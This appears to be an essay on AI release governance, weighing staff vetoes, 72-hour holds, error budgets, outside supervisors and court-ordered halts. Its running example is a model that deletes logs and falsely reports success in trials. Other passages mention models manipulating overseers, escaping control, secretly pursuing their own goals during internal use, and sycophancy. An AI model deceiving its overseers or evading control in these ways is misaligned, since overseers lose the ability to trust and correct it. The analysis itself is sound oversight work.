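People who know they can block a decision alone may also judge it differently. Two groups of theorists have examined this and give opposing advice.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All the members want the best for everyone, but their estimates of the action's value contain random errors. Whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic member, whose estimate is usually too high. The larger the group, the more often a well-meaning member does harm.

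The curse works in reverse when any one person can block a release. If the release is good on balance, the most pessimistic person decides, and that person's estimate is usually too low. Suppose a release is worth one unit to the world and each person's estimate of that value is typically off by one unit. With only four people able to block it, there is about an even chance that at least one will think the release harmful.

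Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can each act alone should first share their evidence. If they still disagree, they could defer to a majority vote, or each could allow for the chance of being the outlier. In one version of their model, each of four such people should act only if the action looks at least one unit better than doing nothing. By the same reasoning, each of four people who can block a release should do so only if it looks at least one unit worse than not releasing, which means letting through a release that looks slightly harmful.

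This advice makes sense when everyone has looked at the same evidence. It would mislead the engineer who found the deleted logs, because the other 99 people have not seen the three bad trials and might object too if they had. Before giving way to the majority, the engineer should make sure the others know what happened.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that lone mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds on that concession. But most of these people took an action that others opposed or revealed a secret, so their record is little evidence about people who block. The liberum veto is a discouraging precedent for blocking. The curse is also milder when a mistake can be undone. A company that wrongly delays a safe model can release it a week later, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

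The other warning is that requiring a unanimous verdict can lead jurors to ignore their own evidence, as Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) illustrates this with three people who must decide whether to adopt a reform that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each privately receives a clue that is right two times out of three. If they pooled their clues, they would adopt the reform whenever at least two were favourable.

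Now suppose everyone must consent. A member with an unfavourable clue knows that refusing matters only if the other two consent. If they consent because their clues are favourable, two of the three clues support the reform, and it is probably good. So the member has a reason to consent despite the unfavourable clue. But if everyone reasons this way, consent no longer reveals much about what people know.

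In the resulting equilibrium, members with unfavourable clues consent about a third of the time. The group picks the better option in 65 per cent of cases, compared with the 74 per cent it could have achieved by counting the clues.

At an AI company, a tester with a mild doubt could likewise reason that a veto makes a difference only if everyone else is satisfied, and that so many satisfied colleagues are probably right. If ten testers reason like this, the company releases the model without learning that ten people had doubts. Bostrom and colleagues recommend almost the same adjustment, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". The adjustment protects the group from one person's error, but it hides information unless people also state their doubts, so a company would need some way to record them.

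Bouton and colleagues propose giving each member three choices: consent, dissent or veto. The reform passes if enough members consent and nobody vetoes it. Someone with a weak doubt can then dissent, which counts against the reform but doesn't block it by itself. In their three-person example, this recovers everything that unanimity lost. A selfish member can still use the veto, though, and Bouton and colleagues assume that such members always will. Apache's fractional votes, which let programmers record an unease they can't justify, serve a similar purpose.

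*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) supports part of this theory. It tested mock juries of three or six people. Under a unanimity rule, many jurors voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information suggested innocence. The juries' verdicts fitted the theory less well than the individual votes did.

Bouton and colleagues cite work by Peter Coughlan showing that voters under a unanimity rule can use everyone's information if they discuss it first and have nearly the same goals. Release committees do talk, but a safety researcher and an executive whose bonus depends on the launch may not have such similar goals. Feddersen said that a unanimity rule "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought" (Chen 2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*).

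### When a delay is worth its cost

Counting objectors leaves open how worried anyone should be before stopping a release. A comparison of costs gives a rough answer.

Let p be the probability that the release will cause a serious harm, and H the size of that harm in money. If the company releases now, the expected harm is p × H. A delay costs D but averts a share r of the expected harm by giving people time to find and fix the problem, so the expected cost of delaying is D + p × H × (1 − r). Delay is cheaper when p × H × r exceeds D, which is the same as p exceeding D ÷ (H × r).

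Suppose a delay costs $50 million, the harm would be $10 billion, and the delay would avert half of it. The company should wait if it thinks the chance of the harm is more than 1 per cent ($50 million divided by $5 billion), even if the release would probably be safe. Nobody has to show that the model is dangerous, whereas in 1986 NASA effectively asked Thiokol to show that the shuttle launch was unsafe.

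A short hold needs even less evidence. If 72 hours cost $2 million and averted only a tenth of the harm, the threshold would be 0.2 per cent. This is a good reason to let one person start a brief hold.

The company can also use the number of objectors to update its estimate of p. Suppose one release in fifty is dangerous, and the same 100 independent people review each release. A dangerous release attracts five objectors on average and a safe one attracts one. Exactly two objectors are more typical of a safe release, so the probability of danger falls from 2 per cent to 0.9 per cent, just below the threshold for the longer delay. With three, it rises to about 4.5 per cent, which is enough to justify that delay. If one release in ten were dangerous, two objectors would be enough, and if it were one in five, one would be enough.

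These figures depend only on the number of objectors, but the content of an objection can matter far more. Someone who shows that a model will help a beginner make a pathogen raises p by more than any number of objectors could. A company that ignored this person because only one other colleague had objected would be discarding its best evidence.

The formula's weak point is that nobody can calculate p for a new AI model the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire. There is no long record of similar models causing catastrophes, and each generation can do things that the last could not. Anthropic has rated catastrophic risk from misalignment "very low" and then "low", but an objector cannot tell from those ratings whether the risk is above or below 1 per cent. One expert may honestly estimate 0.1 per cent and another 5 per cent, and the formula can show that they disagree about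 p but not which of them is right.

The value of r is just as hard to settle. A delay averts nothing if the company repeats the same tests and then releases the same model. It may avert little if a competitor releases something equally dangerous the following week, which is part of Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally. And r could be much higher for published weights than for a hosted model, which the company can switch off after release.

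Sah and Stiglitz point out that slow decisions can reduce a project's value because competitors act in the meantime, as in a race for a patent. D should include that loss, as well as losses to customers, such as those waiting for a security fix. H falls mostly on people outside the company. If executives counted only the tenth of a $10 billion harm that their own shareholders would bear, their threshold would be 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

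An objector can exploit the formula in the other direction by choosing an enormous H. For a harm of $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.01 per cent, and hardly anyone can prove that a risk is smaller than that. The company would have to ask for evidence that the model could cause that much harm, as well as an estimate of the probability.

### Stopping rules fixed in advance

Google's software teams avoid much of this argument by agreeing beforehand how many failures they will tolerate. Engineers who build features want to release them quickly, while those responsible for reliability want fewer changes. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, the balance between them used to depend partly on who negotiated better.

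A team using an error budget first sets a reliability target. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) covers a game service that must answer 99.9 per cent of requests successfully. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, it can fail 1,000 of them. Once it exceeds that budget, the team halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. If people disagree about the calculation or what to do next, the chief technology officer decides.

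Monitoring software counts the failures, so nobody has to accuse a colleague of recklessness. Developers also start to police themselves, because a careless release today could use up the error budget they need for next month's. Google says this works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop launches. A team that finds the freeze inconvenient can easily avoid it by agreeing to a looser target. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze on new features as something of a last resort, even though new releases are among the main causes of Google's outages.

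An AI company could write a similar rule for the engineer's problem, such as refusing to release any model that deletes files it should keep in more than one trial in a thousand. Three failures in forty trials, or 7.5 per cent, would then stop the release at once, and the engineer wouldn't need courage or allies to object.

Proving that a model meets such a target takes a lot of testing. Forty trials without a failure would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 7 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in a thousand, the company would need roughly 3,000 independent trials without a failure. It could feasibly run that many for a task like tidying up files, but not for a hazard that takes weeks of expert work to test.

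A count of failures also treats them all as equal. In Google's example of an app for managing contacts, failing to show profile pictures is a nuisance, but showing one user's private contacts to another could justify shutting down the whole service, even if the number of errors is the same. A budget also allows some failures before releases stop. A thousand failures can be acceptable in a game, but a company cannot wait for a model to help with one biological attack before it freezes releases. For harms like that, the trigger has to be earlier evidence, such as the results of testing what the model can do.

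The worst gap is a hazard that nobody has thought to measure. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), there was no launch test for the flattery in the GPT-4o update. Even a hazard with a test can be missed if failures are counted carelessly. Thurgood requires the team to work on reliability if errors that monitoring miscategorised would have exceeded the budget when counted correctly. A monitoring system that relied on the model's own false reports would have recorded the engineer's three bad trials as successes.

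## Should AI staff be able to veto a release?

An error budget can stop a release without anyone having to object, but only for the kinds of failure it counts. For other failures, a company has to decide who can halt the release. Few people want to give AI staff an absolute veto. The more detailed proposals let someone stop work quickly but make it harder to prolong the stoppage.

### A halt that any employee can start

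In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AI that matches people at every mental task and runs it as a single project. Any member of its technical staff, however junior, could immediately halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger.

The employee would give the instruction to a designated senior colleague, the only other person needed to carry it out. Senior staff would take turns in this post and stay away from the model during their turn, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Within the hour, the employee might have to send a written justification to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the threat looked credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official a few hours later, and the board would make the final decision.

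An employee could stop a run on suspicion alone, but the technical team would need a safety case to restart it. The team would also need safety cases and the approval of a board supermajority to pass certain checkpoints, such as using a model internally or giving it access to more systems. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that long pauses are likely.

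A spy could use the same power to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a milder version in which staff could only request a pause, but worries that a model might escape control while reviewers were reading the request. The proposal instead requires senior sign-off for any pause longer than an hour.

Staff seldom need to act that quickly on a release. They may have only minutes to stop a model that is breaking out, but the engineer with the deleted logs has all evening. A private company also has domestic competitors, which Hastings-Woodhouse's government project would not have.

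### An outside supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues would let staff challenge a decision but give outsiders the power to stop it. Each company would host a supervisory team, paid from a fund that all the companies contributed to, so that no company paid its own supervisors. The team could block only actions on a published list, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to its board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

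Every release would also have a named owner. If a release went badly wrong, a public review would examine whether the owner had disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing. A reasonable decision that turned out badly would not be grounds for blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues fear that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients. Release reviewers could likewise keep extending holds if the company blamed them for every dangerous model they let through but never for a needless delay.

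For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who holds each power. The outside stop would need a contract that takes effect once enough companies sign, and eventually a law. They admit that a company could withdraw from the contract just when a stop would cost it most. The supervisor might also be too timid. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies adopting it.

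### A pledge to stop work together

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on an online forum, needs no cooperation from employers. Researchers would promise to stop making models more capable for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier laboratory made the same promise. The author leaves both numbers open and suggests seven companies, two of them Chinese. A website would keep the signatories' names secret until enough people had joined, and publish only a running total for each company, without naming it.

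This would be closer to a strike than to a formal objection, because no rule would oblige a company to respond. It also goes too far for the engineer, who wants to delay one model and has no quarrel with the rest of the company's work. Requiring N people at every company would reassure researchers that their rivals were stopping too, but the least worried workforce could then prevent the whole stoppage. Participants could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. The proposal still lacks a risk-free way to check where people work without alerting their employers.

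### A judge's order

Anthropic would let a court decide whether to halt a model. In October 2026 it confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the procedure. Independent evaluators would examine the leading developers, which could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and it would have to threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to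 more than 50 people.

Critics thought the government would hardly ever get a court order. The podcast host Rob Wiblin points out that the commerce secretary would have to approve each case personally and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would give no special weight to the department's view. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. Wiblin could not tell whether a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would count as "present or impending". Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says the judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer.

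Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody can use it when necessary. He compared it to emergency action against workplace and chemical hazards. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that under workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. He wants the same for AI, so that the model is taken offline before the case is argued.

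Anthropic has some reason to fear abuse. CNA reports that in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and Wiblin accepts that some officials seem determined to hurt the company. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but said a weaker shutdown power might make sense to people who did not trust the president with a stronger one. But the 45-day limit already restricts what a hostile official could do. Setting a lower standard of proof for the first few days and a higher one for renewal would keep much of the protection against abuse and still let the government act in time.

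As both sides describe the procedure, an employee who found a danger would have to convince an evaluator or the Commerce Department before a judge heard about it. Even then, the engineer's deleted logs would fall far below the threshold.

### The case for executives and boards

The strongest reason to leave releases to executives is that somebody has to weigh one fault against everything else. The engineer knows about the logs, but the chief executive should also know which customers are waiting, what the old model gets wrong, and whether the lawyers or the security team have concerns. An employee with a veto could block the release without considering any of this.

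Executives also answer for the result. A board can dismiss a chief executive who releases a dangerous model, and regulators or customers can sue the company. An engineer whose veto cost the company a billion dollars would face no comparable penalty. The veto would work only if objectors were protected from reprisals, and the more a company protects them, the less it can hold them responsible for a bad objection.

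Giving everyone a veto might even make executives less careful. After the Tosco refinery fire, managers blamed workers for not using their authority to stop the job. If a released model caused harm, an AI executive could likewise blame staff for not vetoing it.

These are good arguments against letting an employee make the final decision, but they are weaker against letting an employee delay it. After a delay of a few days, the chief executive can still weigh the deleted logs against everything else and decide. Holding someone accountable afterwards also does little for people harmed by an irreversible mistake.

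### Who sees the danger, and who speaks for the public

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that technical staff will usually learn of a new danger first because they work directly with the models. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, adds that staff have less pride at stake than their leaders if they change their minds. It suggests that staff could use their scarcity to demand a representative on the board or a works council (an elected body that advises management).

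Staff at the same company can look at the same models and disagree about how dangerous they are. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* describes researchers and executives as divided over whether to continue developing the most advanced models at all. Some employees have urged executives to stop until proper safeguards exist, according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). If any one employee could veto a release, the most worried employee would in effect decide. Someone who wanted development to stop could veto every release in good faith, and no test of a particular model would change their mind.

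A company could avoid this by accepting only objections to a specific fault in the model due for release. That rule would allow the engineer's objection but exclude one from a colleague who thought the whole industry was moving too fast. The colleague might well be right, but whether anyone should build such models is too large a question for one person to settle by blocking a launch.

Neither the engineer nor the chief executive was elected to protect the public, and most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no vote in the company that makes it. A staff representative on the board would be elected, but by people whose jobs depend on the company. This lack of a public mandate is a good reason to give a public authority the final decision on the most serious risks, but it matters less when deciding who should be able to delay a release for three days.

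### Money on both sides

Executives are under strong pressure to release. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that about 40 per cent of the US stock market is now tied to hopes for AI. But many staff own shares too. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post, warns that a pause might provoke a staff revolt like the one that brought back Sam Altman, because a company's best-regarded researchers could lose their roles and take their skills to a rival. It recommends telling staff about a pause well in advance and offering them other projects or paid leave. A commenter suggests paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value if the work stopped.

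Share ownership is therefore a good reason not to put a hold to a staff vote. But a lone objector who owns shares stands to lose money if the objection succeeds, so owning them is little reason for distrust unless the objector is betting on a fall in the share price. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price before the market opened on the day in November when Axios reported that staff feared their companies' unreleased models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The report may not have caused the fall, but news of a blocked release could plausibly cause one. A listed company would have to stop everyone who knew about a hold from trading its shares.

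### Rivals and the cost of waiting

A delay can keep a useful product from customers or let a less careful rival take the lead, even when it does much less harm than it might prevent. Axios reports that the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone.

The argument about rivals is strong against long pauses but weak against short holds, unless staff start one hold after another. A commenter on the work-stoppage pledge guessed that the less trustworthy developers were two to five months behind the leader. On that estimate, a three-day hold would use up 2 to 5 per cent of the lead, while a year's pause would be longer than the lead itself. The estimate is one person's extrapolation from a capability index, but even if the gap were only a month, three days would be a tenth of it.

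Companies could reduce the risk from rivals by agreeing to stop together. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. An agreement between competitors could break antitrust law, so the versions that depend on one may need the government's help.

### What a blocked release leaves running

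A veto limited to releases could stop a company from publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible, but the company could still use the model internally. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be used inside companies first, and some never to be released. They are especially worried that a company could automate AI research with a model that secretly pursues its own goals, and that the model could gain access to more resources without anyone noticing.

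Blocking a release could even make this worse, because the company would still want a return on an expensive model and might use it more heavily in its own research. An objector should therefore have to say which uses the hold covers. The engineer might want to keep the model away from customers' files and the company's own backups, but not object to colleagues testing it on copies.

Stix and colleagues propose an internal team to monitor how the company uses such models and an internal board to oversee the decisions. Anthropic's draft bill would let a court halt internal use as well as a release, which even thezvi calls a big improvement on earlier rules.

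### One objection, from filing to restart

Suppose the engineer's company had a rule that anyone who had built or tested a model, including an outside assessor, could delay its release for 72 hours. They would have to describe a specific fault and the harm it might do, but would not need to know the cause or offer a fix.

At 4:10 on Tuesday afternoon, the engineer files an objection to the next morning's launch. They attach the records of the three bad trials and describe the harm to customers. The objection covers general release and the company's own file systems, but not a trial with twenty customers who keep separate backups.

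A duty officer from outside the launch team has an hour to respond. The officer can check only that the engineer is entitled to object and has completed the form, and cannot decide whether the fault is serious. At 4.40 the officer signs the hold, which locks the release until 4.40 on Friday. The evidence goes, without the engineer's name, to the head of product, who owns this release, and to the board's safety committee.

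This protects the engineer less than it seems to, because everyone on the launch team knows who was testing file systems on Tuesday. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a surrogate argue on an objector's behalf, but that could not hide who ran the tests either. The rule therefore also bars anyone from dismissing the engineer, demoting them or cutting their pay for a year without the safety committee's consent, even if the objection turns out to be a false alarm. After OpenAI's dismissals, an engineer would want to know in writing who they may show the evidence to, so the rule lists those people, including a named outside assessor.

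Two reviewers, one from another safety team and one from the outside assessor, repeat the test on a newly built file system. By Wednesday evening they have run it 400 times, and the model has deleted the logs in six runs. The fault is real but, at 1.5 per cent, rarer than it first appeared. If a thousand customers each used the feature once, about fifteen would lose their logs. On Thursday the reviewers find that it happens mostly when the disk is nearly full, but nobody knows how to train the model out of it.

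On Friday morning the head of product proposes to release the model without permission to delete files. The reviewers confirm that the block works. It does not depend on the model's behaviour, so they don't need thousands of trials to trust it. The reviewers and the head of product then sign a restart note that describes the fault, the restriction and what they still do not understand. The engineer can attach a disagreement but cannot prolong the hold. Nobody wants to launch on a Friday evening, so the model goes out at nine on Monday. The 72-hour hold has delayed the release by five days.

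On Wednesday the chief executive might instead have decided that customers urgently needed a security fix in the new model. Overriding the hold would have required a signed statement explaining why the fix could not wait and why a narrower release would not be enough. The safety committee would have had to receive the statement twelve hours before launch, so that it had time to forbid the override. The company would later have published the statement with the chief executive's name. If the reviewers had still been uncertain on Friday, they could have extended the hold once, for up to two weeks, provided they both signed and the head of product had put forward a plan.

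### How the rule could fail

An employee acting in bad faith could obstruct a rival team's launch using only real faults, since every large model has some. They could save up several trivial ones and file them one at a time. Ten successive holds would delay the release by a month. The company could require later objectors to show new evidence and limit the total delay to, say, ten days unless the reviewers agreed to more. But trivial objections could then use up those days before somebody found a serious fault, and a manager keen to launch might even arrange for that to happen.

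Punishing people for bad objections would also deter good ones. The company could discipline anyone found to have knowingly fabricated evidence, but not those who made honest mistakes. People outside the objector's line of management should make that finding. Someone might still report a real fault out of spite, and the company should probably tolerate this, because the fault exists whatever the motive.

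A captured reviewer is more dangerous because the paperwork can look complete. Suppose the chief executive had chosen both reviewers and they owned a lot of company shares. On Tuesday evening they could blame the deletions on a faulty test, sign the restart note without repeating the trials, and let the release go ahead on time. The record would still show an objection, a review and an answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays the pension. An outside reviewer helps only if the company cannot quietly replace one who says no.

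The engineer could appeal to the safety committee, but that would be useless unless the appeal kept the release on hold, perhaps for another 24 hours. The committee should also receive the raw results, since a summary by captured reviewers would mislead it too. If the committee were also captured, nothing inside the company would stop the release.

The reviewers might also fail to answer. If the hold lapsed automatically on Friday, the company could defeat any objection by ignoring it, but if the hold continued until somebody answered, a lazy reviewer could block a release for weeks. A better default is to keep the release locked but let the chief executive sign an override at any time, so that the company can always proceed but there is a record of who made the decision.

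No default helps if the engineer never files an objection. Before sign-off, the company could ask each tester to choose between "no objection", "objection" and "did not examine this", so that nobody could mistake silence for approval. Some testers would still choose "no objection" out of fear. A year without a hold might mean that the models were good or that nobody dared to object. The company would need confidential interviews, or someone from outside, to find out which.

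### The same fault under a veto and a dissent procedure

The table shows what would happen to the engineer's objection under the delaying rule, an absolute veto and a pure dissent procedure. The dissent procedure would require the company to answer within two weeks but would not delay the launch.

| | Absolute veto | 72-hour hold | Dissent procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday at nine | The release waits | The release waits | The model goes out |
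| Who decides if the fault is tolerable | The engineer | Reviewers, or the chief executive by override | The head of product |
| If the test was faulty | The release waits until the engineer accepts this | The reviewers end the hold | The company loses no time |
| If the fault is real but executives want to proceed | They cannot | They can, after a delay and under a name | They can, with an answer later |
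| If the reviewers are captured | The block remains | The hold ends early | The answer is worthless |

A veto does best against captured reviewers because it does not depend on them. But the engineer must decide alone whether fifteen lost sets of logs per thousand customers is acceptable, and skill at testing software does not qualify anyone to judge that. A veto also gives everyone who wants the launch a reason to spend Tuesday night pressuring one person, as NASA pressured Thiokol. Under the delaying rule, the engineer has done their part by a quarter past four and has no further decision to make.

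A dissent procedure is enough for a fault that does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as a model that formats tables badly, but it would be a poor choice for the logs.

The delaying rule is weakest when the company plans to publish the weights, because publication can't be undone and the chief executive could override the hold after only a few days' thought. The company could instead require approval before publication, rather than wait for an objection. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a simple majority of the board for reversible decisions and a supermajority for irreversible ones. On a board of nine with a two-thirds rule, any four directors could keep the weights private. The engineer would have no veto, but would need to convince only four directors, who could block publication without proving that the model was dangerous.
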